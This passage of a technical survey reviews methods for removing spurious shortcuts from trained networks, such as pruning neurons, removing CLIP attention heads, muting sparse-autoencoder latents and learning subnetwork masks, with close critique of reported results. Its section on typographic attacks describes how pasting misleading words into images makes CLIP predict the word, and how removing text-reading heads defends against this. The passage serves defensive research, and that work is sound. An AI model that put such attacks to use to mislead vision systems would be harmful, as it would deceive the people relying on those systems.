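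Hakemi and colleagues' claim that the method needs no group labels is only partly true. They stop increasing r when the worst group changes or average accuracy falls too far, and the first check requires the accuracy of each group. The copied network also needs images labelled with the spurious feature. For CelebA they used 202,599 such images, more than the 162,770 in the training set, so the validation and test images were apparently among them.

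With the same technique, editing one weight per class reduced accuracy on any chosen class of CIFAR-10 to almost zero and left the other nine nearly unchanged. It worked less well when classes shared features. In a network that sorted digits into odd and even, Hakemi and colleagues could not cleanly remove the digit 3, probably because it looks like an 8. A shortcut that resembles a core feature would presumably cause the same difficulty.

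*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also edits a trained network instead of deleting units. It reports that ten cleaned images were enough to substantially reduce a ResNet-34's reliance on backgrounds in Waterbirds.

### Pruning influential neurons in language models

Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to multiple-choice questions. They suspected that some neurons make a model confident for reasons that hold in one dataset but not in another. To find these neurons, they used integrated gradients on ten questions to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the model's preferred answer, correct or not. They then zeroed between 5% and 40% of the most influential neurons in a single layer, choosing the layer and the percentage by accuracy.

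Cutting the selected neurons raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 70.5% to 78.1% on yes-or-no questions and from 88.6% to 93.5% on judging whether a film review is positive. Three other models improved on all six tasks. Cutting random neurons had almost no effect in most cases, so the choice of neurons mattered.

The link to shortcuts is indirect, because Ali and colleagues don't name a shortcut or divide the questions into groups. They infer that the neurons were harmful from the rise in accuracy. But accuracy could also rise if the model had been choosing "yes" too often and the cut merely weakened that preference, much as the cut on ISIC seems to have shifted the boundary towards "malignant". Ranking the neurons doesn't require correct answers, but choosing the layer and percentage by accuracy does.

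As with image classifiers, retraining helped much more than pruning when enough labelled data existed. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, pruning raised Llama 2's accuracy from 63.1% to 63.8%, while fine-tuning the whole model raised it to 90.1%.

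## Removing attention heads and feature maps in pretrained image encoders

Most of the classifiers discussed so far had a single task, so a feature was either spurious for that task or not. But many image classifiers are small additions to a large pretrained encoder, a network that turns any image into a vector of several hundred numbers. One encoder can serve many classifiers, and a feature that misleads one may be the core feature for another. For example, printed words can mislead a truck classifier but are necessary for classifying road signs.

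OpenAI trained CLIP, a widely used model, on images and captions from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and training makes the vector of an image similar to the vector of its caption. Zero-shot classification compares an image's vector with those of sentences such as "An image of a waterbird" and picks the closest, without further training. One can also train a linear layer on the image vectors, as with the outputs of any penultimate layer.

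### Shortcuts inherited from pretraining

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that encoders can pass shortcuts on to the classifiers built on them. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on chest X-ray vectors from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to radiology. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It correctly classified every negative test image from one hospital but misclassified 10 of 25 negative images from a more varied collection.

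To find the cause, they extended layer-wise relevance propagation to pairs of images. For each entry of the vector, the method computes a heatmap for each image and multiplies the two, then sums the products over all entries, without needing labels. The result scores every pair of regions by how much the pair contributes to the images' similarity. PubMedCLIP represented COVID-19 X-rays as similar largely because of written annotations on them.

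The general version of CLIP relied on a logo in the corner of garbage truck pictures. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders trained without captions, did not, but all three responded more to the people holding fish than to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these results more to the training methods than to the data. Words and faces help CLIP match an image with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by matching two crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle makes the crops easier to match.

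They tested a fix for the logo's effect, using a convolutional version of CLIP. They removed the early-layer feature maps that responded most to text, then measured how well a linear classifier built on the encoder told eight kinds of truck apart. They tested the classifier on 400 images and on copies of those images with a logo pasted into each.

| Feature maps removed | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy with a logo |
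|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Removing a single map restored almost three quarters of the lost accuracy, and removing five restored all of it. With 20 removed, the logo still made no difference, but the classifier got about 15 more images wrong than the intact one did on the original images. The useful range was therefore narrow, as it was for text units in a small classifier. The logo had caused only 18 extra errors, and no control experiment removed other maps. Kauffmann and colleagues also seem to have trained a new linear layer on each pruned encoder, which would correct any shift in the class boundary.

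They argue for repairing the encoder because a repair to one classifier has to be repeated for every new task. But pruning the encoder also affects tasks that need the removed feature, and they didn't test whether the pruned encoder could still read text. They also didn't try to remove the encoder's response to people, which many other classifiers would need.

### What an attention head contributes

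CLIP also comes as a vision transformer, which keeps a vector, called a token, for each patch of the image. An extra class token collects information from the patches, and its final value becomes the image vector. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. A head gives every token a weight and adds a weighted sum to the class token, so its direct contribution to the image vector is

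c = Σᵢ αᵢ P W zᵢ

where zᵢ is token i, αᵢ is its weight, W is a matrix specific to the head, and P converts the result to the space that images share with text. The weights add up to 1.

Because each layer adds its output to what came before, the image vector is the sum of all the heads' contributions and a remainder from other parts of the network. If t is the vector of a class's sentence, scaled to length 1, the score of the class is proportional to

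t·c₁ + t·c₂ + … + remainder

This is the class score formula given at the start, with heads in place of units. Removing a head either deletes its term or replaces that term with its average.

### Removing location heads

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) used this sum to label attention heads with text descriptions. It first found that the last four attention layers make most of the direct contributions. In ViT-L, a version of CLIP with 24 layers of 16 heads each, this left 64 heads to examine.

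Their algorithm starts with 3,498 short image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For each head, it finds the description whose text vector accounts for most of the variation in the head's output across images. It then removes that direction from the head's output and repeats the search. For one head the top descriptions were all about letters of the alphabet, for another they were about shapes, and for several they were about places.

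Gandelsman and colleagues picked out the location heads by hand and replaced their direct contributions with averages. Later layers still received each head's original output, so the heads were only partly disabled. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on Waterbirds before and after the replacement for three CLIP models, ordered from smallest to largest.

| Group | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
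| Waterbird on water | 86.1%, 80.5% | 93.1%, 92.1% | 69.8%, 62.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5%, 81.6% | 66.2%, 77.8% | 37.2%, 43.3% |
| Landbird on water | 45.6%, 57.5% | 47.7%, 72.9% | 71.0%, 87.9% |
| Landbird on land | 96.1%, 94.3% | 94.8%, 94.9% | 96.4%, 98.0% |

In ViT-L, both minority groups improved by more than 11 points and neither majority group lost more than one point, so a shift of the decision boundary towards one class can't explain the gains. The accuracy gap between backgrounds roughly halved for both kinds of bird. The gap also narrowed in ViT-H, but worst-group accuracy rose only to 43.3%. ViT-H recognised only about half of all waterbirds both before and after pruning, and removing location heads doesn't fix a classifier that predicts "waterbird" too rarely.

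As a control, Gandelsman and colleagues removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result. Worst-group accuracy in ViT-L rose from 47.7% to 57.7%, which is 40% of the gain from removing location heads. Choosing the best of five favours the control, but if the random heads came from all layers, many would have had little direct effect. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) uses a stricter control, removing the same number of random heads from the same layers in each of ten trials. That study removes heads to diagnose bias and doesn't propose removal as a repair.

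Gandelsman and colleagues don't state how many location heads they removed. They also didn't measure accuracy after the removal on ordinary images or on tasks such as scene recognition, where location is the core feature.

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) say in *Debiasing CLIP* that labelling heads by hand is slow and often inconclusive. They instead use minority-group images to compare which heads contribute most when the classifier is wrong and when it is right. They treat the heads that contribute most to mistakes as spurious and those that contribute most to correct predictions as class heads. The method then replaces the spurious heads' outputs with averages (zeros worked equally well) and strengthens class information in the other heads. Yeo and colleagues report a gain of over 50% in worst-group accuracy compared with other methods that need no training, but part of it may come from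 strengthening class information rather than removing spurious heads. The comparison also requires group labels, or estimates of them from CLIP.

### Removing heads that read text

A typographic attack adds a misleading word to a picture, such as "Goose" on a photograph of a cat, and CLIP often predicts the word. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) defend against this by removing the attention heads that carry text information to the class token. They pasted words into a fixed area of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by how much of its attention to image patches went to that area. Only a few heads scored high, all in the second half of the network.

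They then went through the heads from the highest score down. They removed a head if doing so raised accuracy on images with misleading words, and skipped it otherwise. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point, or after a long run of skipped heads. To remove a head, they set its contribution to the class token to zero and left the patch tokens unchanged.

The table shows results before and after pruning. The first two tests use 100 ImageNet classes. In the third, the encoder must match a picture of a word with the right entry in a short list.

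| Encoder | Heads removed | Ordinary images | With misleading words | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 74.4%, 75.0% | 46.9%, 66.8% | 55.5%, 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 79.8%, 79.5% | 51.9%, 72.2% | 65.8%, 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 83.7%, 83.4% | 54.1%, 75.3% | 63.5%, 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 83.2%, 82.6% | 46.7%, 68.8% | 65.1%, 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 85.1%, 84.7% | 61.9%, 78.6% | 74.8%, 54.5% |

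Removing attention heads restored between 60% and 73% of the accuracy lost to misleading words, while removing the eight text units in the small classifier restored 28%. The method removed 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B and 29 of 384 (7.6%) in ViT-L. (Hufe and colleagues give a total of 288 for ViT-L, which would mean 12 heads per layer, but Gandelsman and colleagues list 16.) Accuracy also rose by 9 to 31 points on photographs with real handwritten notes.

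The loss on ordinary images is small partly because of the stopping rule. Two datasets, one of food and one of aircraft, are a better test because they weren't used to choose the heads. Accuracy on them fell by at most 1.7 points. But each dataset has about 100 classes, and Hufe and colleagues don't report accuracy by class, so accuracy on a single class could have collapsed without much effect on the average.

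Removing the attention heads lowered accuracy on the reading test by 12 to 31 points, so an encoder repaired for classifying objects is worse at tasks that involve reading. However, the removal changes no other weights, so users can switch the heads off for one classifier and leave them on for another.

In a version of CLIP for skin lesions, pasted words lowered accuracy on one ISIC collection from 77.8% to 55.2%, and removing attention heads raised it to 70.9%. Removing the heads lowered accuracy on the original images by only 0.3 points. The pasted words were added deliberately, but the heads may also respond to artifacts that occur naturally. In ordinary ImageNet pictures, the highest-scoring head in ViT-B attended more to patches that contained watermarks or copyright tags.

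Hufe and colleagues got better results with a simpler defence. They ran a text detector on each image and blurred any text it found, which restored 79% to 90% of the lost accuracy and hardly affected ordinary images. Blurring takes extra computation on every image, whereas removing heads adds none. But removing heads protects only the class token, so systems that pass the patch tokens to a language model can still pick up the text.

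*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* adds a gate that suppresses a text head only when it is unusually active. If φ is the length of the head's contribution on an image, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of φ on images without text, the gate suppresses the head when

(φ − μ) / σ > θ

for a chosen threshold θ. Without the gate, suppressing the heads improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and cost up to 1% on ordinary images. The gate reduced that cost to almost nothing. It can't preserve reading, because text that a user wants the encoder to read would trigger it too.

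### Heads compared with single units

In a transformer, removing a head has an advantage over removing a unit because a head contributes a whole vector, which can change every entry of the image vector. If a background feature is spread evenly over those entries, cutting enough of them to remove it would also remove most of the bird information, as in the earlier example with 512 units. But if a few heads supply the feature, removing them deletes it from every entry and keeps the other heads' contributions. This may explain why location heads were worth removing even though single transformer units looked diffuse. There are also far fewer heads than units, so testing each head is practical.

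But heads can also be polysemantic. The top descriptions for one head in the second-to-last layer of ViT-L include dogs, toddlers, a waterfront and sports. Removing it to suppress water backgrounds would also remove information about dogs. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that many heads have no single role, and that some may have a clear role only in combination with other heads.

A head's attention can also be a poor guide to its effect on predictions. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a head that placed 34.6% of its attention on annotation marks in 62% of chest X-rays. When the researchers painted over the marks, the attention moved to the lungs. Yet removing the head changed only 0.5% of predictions in one model and 5.0% in another. Images with marks were no more affected than images without them. Other heads may have carried the same information,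 or the classifiers may not have relied on the marks. Removing a single head often has little effect. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a 2019 study of the language model BERT found that most of its 144 heads contributed little when removed one at a time. Hufe and colleagues avoided this problem by adding heads to a set and testing accuracy after each addition.

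The strongest support for removing heads comes from text and location, which are so common in captioned images that CLIP has heads largely devoted to them. There may be no such head for a rarer feature, such as a colour patch in one clinic's images. None of these studies compared removing heads with removing units in the same encoder. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* argues that the head is the right level, but its main evidence compares describing a layer's activity separately for each head with describing it for all heads together.

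Dividing the model into finer parts may work even better. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) took the learned features that responded to only one of the two backgrounds, water or land, and replaced each with its average. In a small version of CLIP with a trained linear layer, this raised accuracy on waterbirds on land by 23%. However, the study reports results only for the two groups on land, so accuracy on landbirds on water could have fallen undetected.

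## Muting sparse-autoencoder latents instead of units

Removing a unit or a head also removes any core features it carries. A sparse autoencoder splits a layer's activations into smaller pieces that can be removed separately. It is a small network that converts the activations into a longer list of numbers, called latents, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Most latents are zero on any one image. In a layer with superposition, one unit mixes several features, but ideally each latent responds to only one. One could then mute the latents for the colour patch and keep those for the lesion.

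Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) tried muting sparse-autoencoder latents on ISIC and Waterbirds in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They reported large gains from very few labelled images, but it is less clear that the muting caused the gains.

### From activations to latents and back

In the usual design, the encoder computes latent i from the activation vector a as

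hᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·a + cᵢ)

where training sets the vector eᵢ and the number cᵢ. The decoder gives each latent a direction dᵢ and rebuilds the activations as

â = d₀ + Σ hᵢdᵢ

where d₀ is a constant vector. Ahsan and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the penultimate activations of M training images by minimising

(1/M) Σⱼ ‖aⱼ − âⱼ‖² + λ (1/M) Σⱼ Σᵢ |hᵢⱼ|

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty that pushes latents towards zero, and λ (0.7 here) sets its strength. This step needs no labels.

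They then computed the correlation between each latent and the presence of the spurious feature on a small labelled set. This set contained the same number of images from each group, so the label and the feature were uncorrelated in it, and a latent that responds only to benign lesions would not be mistaken for one that responds to the patch. They set the most correlated latents to zero, decoded the rest, and passed the result to the unchanged last layer.

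Muting latents can work when cutting units fails, as in the earlier layer whose two units each carried both features. If the autoencoder learns a separate latent for each feature's direction, muting the spurious feature's latent leaves the core feature intact.

The loss doesn't always favour learning bird and water as separate latents. Suppose their directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and both appear at strength 1. Two separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ, while a single latent for "bird on water", pointing halfway between them, incurs 1.41λ. Most waterbirds in the training set are on water, so the penalty favours a merged latent for those images. Muting that latent would remove both the bird and the water.

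### Gains from muting 1% of the latents

Ahsan and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet and ResNet-50 on each dataset, muted 1% of the latents, and compared the result with DFR. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 and with 200 labelled images per group.

| Network and dataset | Original | Muting, 25 | DFR, 25 | Muting, 200 | DFR, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
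| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |

For ResNet-50 on ISIC, muting was clearly better than DFR when labels were scarce, but DFR caught up at 200 images per group. With 25 per group, DFR had to fit thousands of weights to 100 images, and it did worse than the original network. For AlexNet on Waterbirds, muting did worse than DFR at every size. Training AlexNet on the same number of images from each group reached 72.1%, so it could learn a much better classifier from this data than muting produced.

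The test sets have only 100 images per group, so the 4.9-point lead over DFR on Waterbirds amounts to about five images. The small spread between training runs (at most 1.2 points for muting) doesn't include the uncertainty from having so few test images. DFR can also do better with more data. Kirichenko and colleagues used it with a larger balanced set and reached 92.9% on Waterbirds.

No class collapsed in the ResNet-50s, since even the worst group ended above 74% accuracy. For AlexNet on Waterbirds, mean accuracy over the four groups rose by 3.7 points, a net gain of 14.8 points summed across the groups. The group that started worst gained at least 21.0 points, so the other three must have lost at least 6 points combined.

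The method also worked with labelled images from only one class, whereas DFR can't be fitted to a single class. With 50 benign images, half of them with a patch, the ResNet-50 reached 74.3% on ISIC. Needing only one class is useful for skin images, where malignant lesions with a patch are almost absent.

### Whether cutting the original units would be catastrophic

Ahsan and colleagues justify using the autoencoder by arguing that muting the network's own units "would decrease performance catastrophically", because these units mix spurious and core features. They don't test this in the paper. As evidence of the mixing, they cite Le and colleagues, who found mixed units but also units that responded only to the patch or only to the lesion.

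The available evidence suggests that cutting units does not generally ruin a classifier. When Le and colleagues later cut the patch units of a ResNet-18, the damage was small and neither class collapsed. Worst-group accuracy on ISIC rose slightly, by 3 points.

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) gives a more extreme example from a ResNet-50 that classified satellite images. Pruning every unit labelled "fishing", 41.65% of the last convolutional stage, left accuracy on all ten classes unchanged to two decimal places. Those units were probably inactive on satellite images. Pruning the units labelled "pink" or "purple", 29.74% of the stage, had a much greater effect. The damage therefore depends on which units are pruned.

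None of these experiments used Ahsan and colleagues' networks. To make the missing comparison, one could simply rank the 2,048 penultimate-layer units of the same ResNet-50 by the same correlation, on the same labelled images, and cut the top 1%.

### The plateau and the missing controls

Accuracy rose sharply as Ahsan and colleagues muted more latents, then stayed almost level until they had muted over 70%. They took this to mean that shortcut and core features are stably separated and that the percentage of latents muted does not need tuning.

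Other explanations are at least as plausible. An L1 penalty can leave many latents that are almost never active, and muting those changes nothing, just as pruning the "fishing" units did. The core features may also be redundant, so that 30% of the latents are enough to classify the images. Similarly, Bau and colleagues found that 20 of 512 units were nearly enough to recognise a scene. In either case, a flat curve shows that the classifier works without most of its latents, but not that the remaining ones are all free of the shortcut.

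The order of muting may also contribute. If the ranking uses the sign of the correlation, latents that respond to water are muted first and those that respond to land last. The land latents would then remain unmuted along the whole plateau and can still mislead the classifier about a waterbird on land.

A more basic problem is that the method changes the network even when it mutes nothing, because the last layer receives â instead of a. If w holds the weights to a class, the score changes by

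−Σ hᵢ(w·dᵢ) − w·(a − â)

where the sum runs over the muted latents. The last term is the effect of the reconstruction error, and it could be large. The L1 penalty makes active latents too small, since every unit of activation costs λ. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this in a small artificial network. Re-optimising the sizes of the active latents raised them by 22.5% on average and removed 91.2% of the squared reconstruction error. Shrinking all the activations while leaving the last layer's bias alone can move the boundary between classes, just as cutting a unit can.

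On ISIC, ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy was between 74.2% and 74.9% whether Ahsan and colleagues used 50 labelled images or 800. They take this as a sign that specific latents clearly encode the patch, but accuracy would be equally steady if it hardly mattered which latents they muted.

Ahsan and colleagues don't report two controls that would settle the question. Decoding without muting any latents would measure the effect of reconstruction alone, and muting a random 1% of them would show whether the choice of latents matters. The accuracy curve's sharp initial rise would be evidence that muting helps if the curve starts from the reconstructed activations, but they don't say whether it starts there or from the original network. Accuracy for every group, which they also don't report, would show whether the network had simply become more likely to predict "malignant".

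Other studies do run such controls. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), zeroing the 50 most important latents lowered a classifier's accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while zeroing 50 random ones left it at 19.2%. Zeroing 100 important latents did less damage than zeroing 50, because some latents were evidence for a class and others were evidence against it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compares the effect of blurring the image region where a latent is most active with that of blurring a random region.

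### SHIFT: letting a person judge the latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, avoid the reconstruction problem by keeping the autoencoder's error term. They treat an activation vector as the reconstruction â plus this error and subtract only the muted latents' contributions, so the model is unchanged when no latents are muted.

Their method, SHIFT, also replaces the correlation with human judgement. They tested it on a classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, that tells professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels gave no way to separate profession from gender.

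Marks and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each latent affected the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and selected the 67 with the largest effects. They read the passages that activated each of these latents and looked at the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, such as latents that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero.

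The table shows results on a balanced test set. The gender column gives the share of predictions that match the person's gender, so 50% means the classifier ignores gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
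| 55 latents chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is much stronger evidence for latents than the image results, because it includes a comparison with the model's own neurons. Removing 55 neurons helped much less than removing 55 latents, even though Marks and colleagues used gender labels to choose the neurons. They gave up on judging neurons by hand because essentially none were interpretable. The neuron result is also another case in which removing polysemantic units improved accuracy.

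The comparison uses equal numbers of latents and neurons, but that may not make it fair. In a separate grammar task, fewer than 100 nodes of the latent-based circuit explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. If gender is spread as widely across neurons, 55 of them carry only a small part of it, and removing several hundred might have helped more or done more harm.

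SHIFT needs no labels for the shortcut, but someone must recognise which latents are irrelevant, which is easy for gender in a biography and harder for a texture in a scan. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model for this step and extended the test to the larger Gemma-2-2B. Scores before and after this filter correlated at 0.81, and the model judged most of the preselected latents interpretable, so the ranking had already done much of the selection. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranks latents with a probe trained to predict the spurious signal, which requires labels for that signal. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a rival method that uses fewer latents and much less computing time than SHIFT on the same biographies.

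### Latents in CLIP

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) used both random latents and original neurons as controls in experiments on images. They trained autoencoders with 49,152 latents on each 768-dimensional layer of a small CLIP model, then zeroed the latents whose average activation was higher by some threshold on images with the spurious feature.

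Two rules set the threshold using validation images. The strict rule selected for the best overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed rule prioritized worst-group accuracy and allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%. On CelebA, the classifier predicted gender, with blond hair as the spurious feature. The table shows each method's worst-group accuracy in its best layer.

| Dataset and rule | Original | Latents | Random latents | Original neurons |
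|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 77.8% | 81.1% | 77.8% | 78.9% |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.8% | 86.7% | 78.9% | 80.6% |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.4% | 24.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.4% | 36.6% | 22.6% | 22.4% |

Muting random latents made almost no difference, so the choice of latents mattered. The gains are modest, though. If the worst group on CelebA is the test set's 180 blond men, the gains there amount to 6 and 16 more images classified correctly. The reported gains also come from the best of 12 layers and several autoencoders, picked by test accuracy. In some other layers on Waterbirds, the relaxed rule lowered worst-group accuracy to around 20%.

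The neuron results don't show whether cutting neurons is dangerous, because Joseph and colleagues tuned the threshold for neurons too. They would have rejected a threshold that did serious damage on validation images in favor of one that cut few neurons or none. The identical Waterbirds figures in every layer suggest that this often happened. The results do suggest that no set of neurons ranked by activation contrast helped on Waterbirds, whereas some sets of latents did.

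Muting latents also made the model less easily misled by words pasted into images. Muting 495 latents, about 1%, in the last layer raised accuracy on one benchmark from 54% to 79% and on two others by 4 to 6 points. It lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 points. *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) proposes a repair for models of this kind that needs no labels.

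### Whether a matching latent has any effect

Muting a latent can have no effect even when its decoder direction closely matches the target feature, because the latent may not be active when the feature is present. Bal studied this in an artificial network whose true features were known, counting a feature as found if some latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 features found had a matching latent that never became active when the feature was present. In a poorly trained one, 3 of 18 did. (Bal's headline figure of 77% comes from an earlier run and includes matches below 0.90.) In GPT-2-small, with a looser threshold of 0.5, 1 of 7 did.

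The cause was often geometric. Two features can share one direction with opposite signs, as in the toy models of superposition. A single latent then matches both almost perfectly, but it responds to only one because latents can't be negative. Better training doesn't remove this failure.

The objection applies to matching latents by direction. It barely applies to the method of Ahsan and colleagues, who rank latents by activation, because a latent that is always zero correlates with nothing. It applies more to Joseph and colleagues' defence against pasted words, which also mutes latents whose directions resemble those of latents already chosen. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Barbalau, Paduraru and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that decoder directions represent the features and use the encoder's weights for debiasing instead.

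A latent that ranks high by activation may have little effect when removed. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows mathematically that observing how latents and outputs vary together is not, in general, enough to determine what an ablation will do. In one example, where Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

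Across four language models, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a latent would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases, while a linear probe on the latent's activation was right in only 17% to 35%. The probe did worse than guessing partly because it often predicted zero, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. It read only the last word's position, where many of the latents were never active.

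An image classifier's penultimate layer has no such positions, and its class scores are a linear function of the activations. Muting latent i there lowers the score by exactly hᵢ(w·dᵢ), so there is no need to predict the effect from a correlation. The correlation also leaves out w·dᵢ, so a latent can correlate perfectly with the patch and still have no effect on the score if its direction dᵢ is perpendicular to the class weights w. Multiplying each latent's activation contrast by w·dᵢ would rank latents by how much they contribute to the shortcut's effect, with almost no extra computation.

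The latents also depend on the training run. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points and paired each latent with its closest counterpart. Li then removed each latent separately and compared the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. The pass rate was 12% in a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% in a late layer of SigLIP (an encoder similar to CLIP), and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 where the autoencoders had half as many latents. Using a combination of up to eight latents instead of one hardly helped.

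A list of patch latents is therefore of little use with any other autoencoder. The repair may still be repeatable with a new autoencoder, because many latents together can have the same effect even if no single latent has a counterpart there. Ahsan and colleagues trained a new autoencoder for each of their three runs and got nearly the same accuracy every time.

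## Learned masks that search for a subnetwork without the shortcut

Most of the methods described so far score each unit, head or latent and cut those that score highest. Another approach is to learn the whole set of cuts at once by training a mask, a list of zeros and ones that marks which parts of the trained network to keep. The parts that remain form a subnetwork, and the hope is that a classifier that relies on a shortcut contains a subnetwork that doesn't.

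### How a mask is trained

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) introduced the usual technique in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* to find the weights responsible for a particular function. They freeze the trained weights and give each weight i an adjustable number lᵢ. The probability of keeping the weight is

σ(lᵢ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−lᵢ))

which starts at 0.9. At each training step they draw a random mask with these probabilities, run the network with only the weights it keeps, and measure the loss. A choice between zero and one has no useful gradient, so they first compute a value in between,

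sᵢ = σ((lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

where U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the temperature τ controls how close sᵢ usually comes to zero or one. The network keeps the weight if sᵢ exceeds 0.5, but training computes the gradient as if it had multiplied the weight by sᵢ.

Training adjusts the numbers lᵢ to minimise

task loss + α Σ lᵢ

The second term, weighted by α, encourages sparsity by lowering the keep-probability of any weight that does little to reduce the task loss. The final mask keeps every weight with a probability above 0.5. It is binary, so the kept weights have their original values. A mask with fractional values could rescale them and change what the network computes.

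A ranking usually scores each unit while the rest of the network is intact. Mask training tests each weight while many others are missing, so it can handle duplicates, which seem unimportant when scored one at a time. It can also remove single connections. Dreyer and colleagues' experiments included a unit that responded to both lipstick and boar, and a mask could cut the connections that carry the lipstick signal while keeping the others. But the basic procedure doesn't identify the shortcut, so whether the mask removes it depends on the loss and on the images used to train the mask.

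### Modular Risk Minimization

In *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) trained a network on coloured digits whose colour was correlated with the label, then trained a mask on images with the same distribution as the test set. The mask found a subnetwork of the biased network that recognised the digits well. This shows that a suitable mask can exist, although the experiment used images from the test distribution to find it.

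Zhang and colleagues describe a practical method, Modular Risk Minimization (MRM), that doesn't need those images. The user trains the full network, learns a sparse mask, and retrains the surviving weights from their original starting values. The last step follows the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains small subnetworks that train well from those starting values.

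Zhang and colleagues reported improvements on several tasks, but MRM did poorly when Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested it on strongly biased data in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*. The table also includes their own method, Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning (DCWP). In the coloured digits, colour usually matches the digit, and in Corrupted CIFAR-10, the type of image corruption usually matches the class. The table gives accuracy on test sets with balanced groups, except for the portraits, where it gives accuracy on the minority groups only.

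| Dataset | Minority share in training | Ordinary training | MRM | DCWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.5% | 62.4% | 61.0% | 93.4% |
| Coloured digits | 5% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 22.0% | 23.9% | 35.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 45.7% | 47.0% | 56.2% |
| Portraits (BFFHQ) | 0.5% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

MRM stayed within about 2.5 points of ordinary training. A likely reason is that it learned the mask with the ordinary loss on biased images, which favours keeping the shortcut. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) report in *Agree to Disagree* that MRM and similar methods fail when the shortcut predicts the label perfectly in training. In that case, keeping the shortcut doesn't increase the loss on any training image.

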